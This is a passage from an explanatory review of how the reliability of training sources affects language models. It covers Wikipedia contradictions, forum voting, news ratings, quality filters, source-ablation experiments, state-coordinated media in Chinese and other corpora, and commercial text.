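In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked scientists to review articles on the same subjects from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. Across 42 subjects, the reviewers found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They found four serious errors in total in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed the results. The comparison covered only science, and is now mainly of historical interest because Wikipedia has changed so much since.

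Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often statements in English Wikipedia contradict each other. They drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy. Their system, which combines a language model with a search tool, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed 23 of these as contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably higher, because the system will have missed some contradictions.

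The 3.3% figure is the share of sampled statements that conflict with another statement, and the share that are false could be lower or higher. It could be lower because the sampled statement may be the correct one of the two. If each false statement conflicts with one true one, correcting for this would at most halve the figure. The share could be higher because many facts appear in only one article, where nothing can contradict them, and because an error that several articles share produces no contradiction. Nobody knows how many errors are missed in these two ways.

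Many of the contradictions are small. Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from articles Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. About 55% concerned numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by one, often dates. In a larger error, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave a birth date that made him 34. Mistakes like these resemble the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments, so a model that has also read other accounts of Costa's life could easily learn the right age.

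The system flagged 17.7% of statements about history and 5.6% of those about mathematics. Semnani and colleagues conclude that narrative subjects are more prone to contradictions than technical ones. But these rates include unconfirmed flags, and about half of all flags turned out to be wrong. The differences between subjects are also uncertain because there were only 44 flags across many subjects.

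Contradictions in Wikipedia can distort tests of models too. Semnani and colleagues examined FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia, and found that other Wikipedia passages contradicted 7.3% of the claims the dataset labels as supported. A system that rejected one of these claims because of the contradicting passage would be marked wrong, even if the passage was right.

### Differences between language editions

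All of these figures are for English. Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, who often use different sources. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) reviews research which found that the other editions cite millions of sources that English Wikipedia doesn't, and that sources which editors in one language consider unreliable often remain in use in others.

*Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) compared tables across Wikipedia's language editions and found conflicting values, outdated figures and missing entries. Often, editors of one edition had updated a figure earlier than the others or used a different source. Some values therefore conflict because they describe different years, not because one is false. In a study of *WikiGap* (2025), a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia what other editions contain, one frequent editor said that the English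 article sometimes lacked crucial information.

The same study cites evidence that models often fail to retrieve a fact in one language that they learned in another, so a model trained on many languages may not combine the best of each edition. An error that Polish editors have corrected may still appear in the model's English answers. These studies looked for differences between editions and did not check which version was right, so the editions' relative error rates remain unknown.

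### Do votes on forums track correctness?

Forums rely less on citations and more on other users to spot mistakes. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the site lists the highest-scoring answers first, as *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) describes. Votes should track correctness best where voters can test an answer themselves, for example by running code.

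Even there, voters influence each other, much like reporters who copy each other, so their votes aren't independent. Answers at the top of the page get more attention. According to research cited in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), once the person who asked the question had accepted an answer, users voted for it over alternatives that had previously scored as well or better.

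The same paper cites evidence that scores, reputations and the "accepted" mark have misled programmers into using insecure code. Testing doesn't always catch this kind of mistake, because insecure code often works until someone attacks it. Voters can therefore report that an answer solved their problem without knowing that it made their code insecure.

Answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when first posted, and that users later updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. These percentages don't measure what share of all answers is wrong, but they suggest that errors can last for years on a site where anyone can point them out.

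People who vote on answers in health forums usually have no way to test them. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined 300 Reddit posts in which people asked about their skin, and the top comment on each. Three dermatologists made their own diagnoses from the posts. In 31% of cases, the top comment suggested a diagnosis that none of the three had given.

Some of those comments may have been right. The dermatologists saw only the posts and photographs, and all three agreed on just 52.3% of cases. The study also looked only at top comments, so it can't show whether better advice got more votes than worse advice.

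Advice on Reddit's main dermatology forum ranges from homeopathic remedies to treatments recommended by volunteer dermatologists, according to *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums*. A model might tell the two apart by their wording, but anonymous users rarely offer proof of their qualifications. *Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use* found that most posts on forums where patients discuss medicines were harmless, and that users often told each other to see a doctor. But harmless advice can still be inaccurate, and most posts gave no clear source.

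There is good evidence that voters sometimes reward wrong answers, but not enough to say how often. To calculate a likelihood ratio for votes, we would need to know how correct and incorrect answers score across a whole forum. The ratio would probably be well above 1 for questions that voters can easily test, and close to 1 for questions about popular medical myths.

### Corrections and jokes

A forum thread can contain an error and its correction on the same page. Suppose someone asks whether cracking their knuckles is harmful. One person replies that it causes arthritis, another replies that it doesn't and links to a study, and a third jokes that their own fingers fell off. During pretraining, a model learns to predict all three replies.

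The second reply could be more useful to a model than an encyclopedia article that never mentions the myth, because it connects the false claim with the true one. Results from Mayne's group suggest the reply will help most if it states the truth directly instead of only calling the claim a myth.

The correction also has to be in the training corpus. A crawler may copy the page before anyone posts the correction, or a developer's software may keep the answers and discard the comments below them. Zhang and colleagues advise programmers to read the whole thread, including comments, to avoid obsolete advice, but a model trained only on the answers can't use the comments.

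The third reply might easily get the most votes. *A survey of Community Question Answering* (2017) notes that memes and sarcastic one-liners often score highly without answering the question. People can vote for a reply because it is correct, kind or funny, and the score doesn't separate these reasons. Human readers know that cracking your knuckles doesn't make your fingers fall off, but irony is harder to recognise when the false claim is plausible.

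*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested whether models treat jokes as fact. Its questions drew on stories from satirical websites such as the Onion and on ironic or misleading Reddit posts, which the models had probably seen in training. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a model named Italy, described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders and attributed the story to the newspaper Le Monde.

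The model may not have learned this from the satire. The question implied that some country had such a plan, so a model that accepted this premise could have made up the rest. The instructions also mattered. A short answer leaves little room to explain that a story is a joke, and when Le Jeune and colleagues asked for brief answers, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with scores falling by up to 20%.

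### How reliable is news?

News organisations employ editors, publish corrections and risk their reputations when they are wrong, but they also have to publish quickly, often before the facts are clear. Large studies usually measure the reliability of outlets rather than of single articles. NewsGuard, for example, gives each news site a score from 0 to 100 and considers those below 60 unreliable. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports that NewsGuard was tracking over 6,000 sites, of which 2,534 scored below 60.

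The count gives a small website as much weight as the BBC, and an unreliable site may publish many accurate articles, so it doesn't show that two-fifths of news is false. Raters also judge how a publisher works. The Google Search study used a second list of unreliable sites, from Grinberg and colleagues, who defined fake news partly by whether a publisher has the intent and procedures to produce accurate content.

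Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that six sets of reliability ratings for websites generally correlated highly with one another, and combined them into one score for 11,520 sites. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses this score as its standard of reliability. The agreement makes it less likely that the ratings reflect one rater's politics. But raters may read the same fact-checks and apply similar criteria, so their ratings may not be independent.

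The ratings cover very little of the web. Wettig and colleagues found about 14.7 million website domains in their sample, and the 11,520 rated sites would make up less than one in a thousand of these even if the sample contained them all. Unrated sites are not necessarily reliable. *CRED-1* (2026), an open list of sites with known credibility problems, tells users to treat any unlisted site as unknown.

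*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study mainly about offensive language, comes closest to auditing a training corpus by source. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. The study identified 2.3 million of these pages by matching them with an open copy of the corpus. At least 272,000 of them, or about 12%, came from news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rated low or mixed for factual reliability.

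Requiring a modest number of votes didn't keep out unreliable news. The figure is a minimum because many sites had no rating, but it counts pages from unreliable outlets rather than false statements. It also comes from a 2019 corpus that OpenAI assembled in an unusual way. No similar count seems to exist for the far larger corpora used to train current models.

### What quality filters select for

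Developers could make a corpus more accurate by choosing better pages. In practice, they usually train a classifier to recognise text that resembles examples they consider good. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the common assumption is that a model will do better if its training text resembles a small trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or books.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested whether filtering web text for quality also selects for accuracy in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, training it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones.

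The two groups received nearly identical scores, and the small difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.085). With this many articles, that *p*-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing the filter would differ by only about two percentage points at any cut-off. This filter could not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, though a filter could still improve accuracy by removing spam and keeping news.

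The filter's scores depended much more on subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Longer pieces and those from schools in richer, more urban areas also scored higher, while pieces that used "I" or "you" scored lower. In a collection of English exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

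Filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia can even penalize expert writing. Longpre and colleagues examined a similar filter, which Google had used for PaLM, and found that it gave low scores to academic papers and to medical research from PubMed. They warn that such a filter may remove useful specialist text. For example, it might keep a blog post about arthritis but remove the study that disproved the myth that cracking your knuckles causes it.

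Newer filters are designed to recognise educational value instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a large Llama model rated how educational web pages were, and a small classifier learned to predict those ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this filter and two similar ones. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information.

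All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the other two filters' averages rose slightly more. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of pages changed from rejected to accepted. Part of the problem is the ratings that the filters learned from. When people rated 100 pages on which style had made a large difference, they scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model had.

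This experiment tested style rather than truth, and apparently no one has repeated Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of reliable and unreliable news on these filters. But a change of style alone can get a page accepted, so a false page written like an encyclopedia should have a better chance than the same page written like a blog. FineWeb-Edu also raises the share of text about health from 6.5% to 14.3% in Wettig and colleagues' sample. If the filter doesn't distinguish good medical advice from bad, it will increase the share of both.

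According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the DCLM filter's examples of good text included high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the filter uses votes indirectly. This may be why DCLM raised the share of comment sections and discussion forums while FineWeb-Edu nearly halved it.

Newer filters may still make a corpus more accurate by changing the kinds of text it contains. Wettig and colleagues trained one model on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu filter, and another on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats. The random pages gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement on standard tests, compared with 35% in the same experiment with the DCLM filter. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore came from selecting more science, health and encyclopedic text rather than finding the best pages of each kind. These tests measured knowledge and common sense,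 not whether a model repeats misconceptions.

### What happens when a source is removed?

Training a model without a source is a more direct way to find out what that source contributes. Longpre and colleagues did this with the Pile, an open corpus that combines 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine categories and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out one category each time. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 datasets. The table compares each model's average score with that of a model trained on the whole corpus.

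| Category removed | Share of corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social text | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing the general web did the most damage and removing Wikipedia did very little, but this doesn't show that the web is more accurate. Common Crawl was the largest category, and Longpre and colleagues didn't replace the text they removed, so removing it also shrank the corpus the most. Size doesn't explain everything, since removing books (7% of the corpus) did more damage than removing code (19%). The researchers think varied sources matter most because they cover so many subjects. For example, removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic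 questions by 5.9, while removing academic papers raised them by 2.2.

The smaller changes may be noise. Without Wikipedia, the model scored 5.3 lower on questions about web text but 7.2 higher on a set of deliberately altered questions, and there is no obvious reason why removing an encyclopedia would have both effects. Many of the tests also provide a passage that contains the answer, so they measure reading as well as knowledge. None of them measured whether the model preferred true claims to popular false ones.

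More recently, researchers have removed documents about particular facts instead of whole sources. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents relevant to a fact made a model more likely to learn it, and removing them made it less likely. But some models failed to learn a fact despite the extra documents, and others learned it even after the researchers had removed the documents they could find.

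*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian text about certain subjects to test whether a model could still answer from what it had learned in another language. To help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing text, it also removed a similar amount of text at random. The random removal left accuracy almost unchanged, provided that the evidence for the facts remained.

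If the same is true of whole sources, removing Wikipedia would do little harm where other pages repeat its facts, and more where it is the main source. For the knuckle myth, the effect would depend on how many of the remaining pages contradict it. An experiment could test this by training one model with Wikipedia and another with the same amount of forum text on the same subjects in its place, then asking both about common misconceptions. Without such a test, we can't say how much of a model's accuracy comes from encyclopedias being right and how much comes from the rest of the web repeating their content.

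## How does state propaganda affect what models learn?

Most errors on Wikipedia and forums come from people acting separately, such as an editor who mistypes a date or a Reddit user who misjudges a rash. But a government can make hundreds of outlets publish the same account and stop others from contradicting it. A training corpus will then contain more copies of the government's claim and fewer corrections.

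The main evidence on how state propaganda affects models comes from *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They use the term "state-coordinated media" instead of "propaganda", because people sometimes use "propaganda" to attack media they oppose. Their term means news text that a government scripts or curates, whether it is true or false and whatever outlet publishes it.

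### Why propaganda is harder to discount than scattered error

When people make different mistakes, the right answer can still be the most common one, but when every newspaper prints the same government script, they all repeat the same claim. Krestnikov's models generally did not prefer correct answers to errors that followed one coherent rule, and a government produces errors of that kind when it keeps its false claims consistent with each other.

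Propaganda is also hard to recognise by its style. In China, commercial newspapers print government scripts as well as their own reporting. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of the rating service NewsGuard, who warns that foreign propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. LLaMA-2 preferred newspaper text to novels and social media posts, and a model with that preference would presumably favour scripted news articles too.

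Much state-coordinated text is also true. When Waight and colleagues gave Claude Opus the first half of a scripted passage from May 2015 about an interest rate cut, the model completed it almost word for word, including the new one-year lending rate of 5.1%. In an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a tag standing for a usually reliable source led a model to rely on wrong definitions. Accurate state reports could similarly make a model more likely to learn false ones from the same source, but this is a guess, because a real outlet is much harder to identify than a tag.

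Censorship adds to the problem by removing text that contradicts the government. Suppose that, without interference, 40 web pages would support the official account of an event and 60 would contradict it.

| | Pages that support it | Pages that contradict it | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Government adds 40 pages | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Government removes 45 pages | 40 | 15 | 73% |
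| Government does both | 80 | 15 | 84% |

Any one of these interventions would change the most likely answer of a model that only matched frequencies. In this example, removing 45 pages has a larger effect than adding 40. It is also harder to undo, because developers can delete duplicate copies of a script but can't recover pages that a censor deleted before a crawler arrived, or that people were afraid to write.

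### How much state media is in training text?

Waight and colleagues searched the roughly 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped with Chinese state-coordinated media. They compared the pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

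A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article in either collection. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of page-article pairs that had only just passed it. One judged that 86% of the pairs contained copied text, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was much higher among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

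The researchers could identify only 12% of the matching pages as coming from Chinese government or Chinese news websites. The ten sites with the most matches included a site for reading fiction and the sites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the study, describes in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages until it looks like part of the wider information environment. A model that classified these pages by their web addresses would miss the connection to the government.

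Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, often because they combined several unrelated items. This may be why so many remained in CulturaX even after its creators removed duplicates. Some matches may come from official phrases that many writers use, rather than from copying a particular article. Waight and colleagues think the spread of these phrases is probably the more common cause.

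The researchers also compared the amount of state-coordinated text with the amount from Chinese Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own site supplied only 0.04% of the pages, about 41 times fewer than the pages that matched state-coordinated text. But this comparison includes copies of state text on any site and leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it on 0.13% of pages, which reduces the gap to about 12 times.

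Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media across many more languages. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora, for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. The total includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so it is not a count of propaganda.

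State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share was much higher in some languages with less text online. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from government-controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
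| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The share for Chinese was 0.2%, about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found by looking for copied text. The two studies used different corpora and different lists of sources, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that counting official websites misses most of the state's text.

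English web crawls now contain much less text from independent public broadcasters. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Pages from controlled outlets more than doubled in 2016. In late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but using the 2022 classifications gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Blocking crawlers can have the same effect on a corpus as censorship, since it removes text that might contradict a government's account.

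Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreign readers. Li and colleagues' case study of the war in Ukraine used 215,984 English articles from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They extracted factual statements from the articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements only from the Russian side. When both sides covered Crimea, they sometimes described the same event differently. One Russian statement was that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, and a Ukrainian one was that Russia had annexed it. Both refer to a real change of control in 2014, so a test that covered only who controlled Crimea afterwards would miss the disagreement.

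### Have commercial models memorised state media?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could recite state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of this text, and a similar number that were common on other Chinese pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

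The five models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The models had probably seen the state phrases in training rather than simply guessed them, because these phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. When the researchers looked up the openings in a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones.

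This doesn't show that the models treat the phrases as true. A model can recite a slogan, like a line from a play, without repeating the slogan's message when asked about politics.

### Changing a model's answers by training it on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news articles and a second on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text.

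They gave all three copies and the original model the same brief post-training in English, then asked them 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to China's government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

Some of the changes were large. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called China an autocracy.

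The unscripted news and the ordinary pages also made answers more favourable, though less so than the scripted news. This may be because people writing in Chinese tend to be more positive about China, or because of censorship, which has also shaped the ordinary pages. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that scripted articles have a larger effect than other Chinese news on similar subjects.

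The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. So training text in one language can affect what a model tells people who don't read that language.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect on deployed models. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by text they have seen recently. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training in the same language as the articles may counteract some of it. The main result still held for the newer Llama 3.1.

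### Asking the same question in two languages

If state-coordinated text affects commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to its subject.

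The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China, but 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries. So the model wasn't just more positive about everything when it answered in Chinese.

When language models judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference between languages. Claude Sonnet's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 68.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models' Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

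The same difference appeared with 952 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese political prompts to ChatGPT, about half were requests to write something, such as a school essay. If people publish what it writes, official phrasing could return to the web under their names and become part of later training data.

The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government could influence much of the text in that language. They included Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Norway and Denmark. Four models answered questions about each country in its own language and in English. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

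The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in that country's own language. For the countries with the freest press, the models' answers either differed little between languages or tended to be more critical in the local language.

Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much people write online and what they write about their country. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country where people speak the language, so these languages don't simply produce more positive answers about any government. It also held when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison. But the comparison can't separate the effect of state media from the effects of sincere patriotism or of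 people avoiding criticism for fear of punishment.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority. The researchers therefore repeated their main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5. Every newer model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries.

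The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones. Larger models tend to memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't show that developers now use more state media.

Messing also compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both languages. The web text may not be the cause, since China's government regulates DeepSeek directly and the company can change a model's political answers in post-training. The results for American models are better evidence of influence through training text, because China's government has no such control over their developers.

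### Favourable answers are not necessarily false

All of these tests measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate they were. Many of the questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, have no answer that a fact-checker could mark as right or wrong. Even for factual questions, a more favourable answer could be more accurate if the English answer was unfairly critical. The tests are good evidence that governments can influence what models learn, but they don't measure how many false beliefs result.

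The blog flyingpenguin makes the related criticism that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English sources. This is a fair objection to treating the English answers as neutral, since the difference between a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. But the objection doesn't affect the Llama experiment, which compared answers in the same language before and after training. Waight and colleagues also say that any large institution, including companies and religious groups, could influence models in this way.

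This influence can also be useful. The researchers briefly studied vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and concluded that public health communication influences models too. Just as a propaganda department may teach a model a slogan, a health ministry that publishes the same correct schedule on hundreds of pages may teach it the right age for a vaccine.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy, but they studied retrieval rather than training. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and compared the answers with Wikipedia's. Giving the models state media articles lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Giving them Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected, since the answers were scored against Wikipedia. Newer models may handle conflicting articles better.

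Retrieval can also fail when only propaganda sites have covered a subject, because the chatbot's search then finds no true story to compare with the false one. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers counted for each model.

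### Filtering out propaganda

Developers can remove propaganda before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers first used blocklists of websites that bodies such as Latvia's media regulator had banned in the EU for spreading propaganda.

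The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material, so the developers used software to sort the documents into 200 groups according to which words tended to appear together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Blocking websites takes little effort and doesn't affect other sites, but it misses text that has moved elsewhere. If the Chinese results hold more generally, blocking could miss most of the text, since only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Blocklists also need updating as new sites appear, such as those of the Pravda network, which republishes Russian state news under many addresses.

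Filtering by topic catches copies wherever they appear, but it also removes accurate writing on the same subjects. A group of documents about war could include a Kremlin script, an independent journalist's investigation and a Ukrainian's account in Russian of the shelling of Kharkiv. The 5% figure includes everything the filter removed, so it doesn't show how much of that was propaganda.

In the Chinese data, deleting pages by political keyword could remove a lot of useful text. Even for the keyword with the highest match rate, only 24% of pages matched state-coordinated text, so deleting every page with that keyword would remove about three other pages for each match. Some of these would also be propaganda, because the two collections of articles cover only part of what the state publishes, but others might be the independent accounts that a model most needs.

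A topic filter could also leave a model with little Russian text about the war. The model might then rely on text in other languages or on search results, including the Kremlin-aligned sites in the GDI report. A more precise filter would delete only passages that match known propaganda scripts, but developers would need a collection of scripts from each government.

Any filter also requires someone to decide which sources count as propaganda. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. It lists Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as independent. In 2025 it reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to state-controlled. The change affected 58% of the English pages from American state media, including articles published years earlier. A developer who excluded all state-controlled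 outlets would have kept those articles in 2024 but removed them in 2025.

The classification is also based on whether the state controls an outlet, and Li and colleagues say they don't judge whether any outlet is truthful. Excluding every state-controlled outlet would remove accurate reports of elections and earthquakes along with the propaganda. It would also remove about a tenth of FineWeb-2's Uyghur pages.

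Filters can reduce propaganda in a corpus, but they can't replace what censorship has removed. Developers would have to add text to do that, for example by licensing the work of exiled journalists or translating independent reporting from other languages. They would still have to choose whose reporting to add.

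## How does advertising affect what models learn?

A company can spread a favourable account of its product across many websites, much as a government can spread an official script, but it usually can't make other people delete what they wrote. It may not need to, because few people write at length about an ordinary hand cream unless they sell it or earn money when others buy it. A training corpus may therefore contain little that contradicts the sales pitch. Commercial text can also mislead without stating anything false, so a model could learn every claim correctly and still give bad advice.

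### How true sentences can mislead

Imagine a product page that reads, "Loved by thousands, our award-winning KnuckleEase gel contains natural menthol and supports comfortable joints." Suppose a fact-checker confirms that the gel won a small trade award, that thousands of customers gave it five stars, and that it contains menthol. The claim that it "supports comfortable joints" is too vague to check. Lawyers call such claims puffery, and American and British law generally allows them on the grounds that sensible buyers won't rely on them. Yet a reader with arthritis might well conclude that the gel treats it.

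A quality filter would be even less likely to reject the sentence. *Olmo 3* describes deleting lines with shop phrases such as "items in cart", but this sentence has none. It is grammatical and could end a clear, accurate explanation of how joints work, the kind of page that filters for educational value select.

Selective praise can have a similar effect across a corpus. Suppose the gel beat a placebo in two of ten trials. Its maker and 50 other sites each describe only the two successes, while one independent reviewer describes all ten trials. The corpus then contains 104 reports of success and 8 of failure. All of these reports are true, but a model that matched their frequencies would generate reports of success 93% of the time, although the gel succeeded in 20% of its trials.

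The 50 other sites might be affiliates, which earn a commission when a reader follows their link and buys the product. An affiliate reviewer may sincerely like the gel, but earns nothing by telling readers not to buy it. Fake reviewers lie about having used it, and models are poor at detecting the lie. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models' accuracy at telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones was close to chance, though probes on their activations separated the two well. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could tell machine-written product reviews from real ones.

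Companies also pay for advertorials, which are advertisements in the form of articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) found that problematic advertorial sites contained more text than either ordinary advertisements or news articles, and often closely resembled news. This resemblance could make models more likely to learn their claims, since LLaMA-2 tended to favour the newspaper version when sources conflicted. A "sponsored" label may warn human readers, but the software that extracts text from a page could remove it. Even if the label remained, it might have little effect, because models trained by Mayne and colleagues learned false claims from documents that opened and closed with explicit warnings.

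### How much commercial text do training corpora contain?

Product pages are the most obvious kind of commercial text, and they made up 11.5% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues classified. The table shows what percentage of the text was in five other formats that often promote something, before and after the two quality filters.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
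| Organisations' news and announcements | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicles, such as "top 10" lists | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

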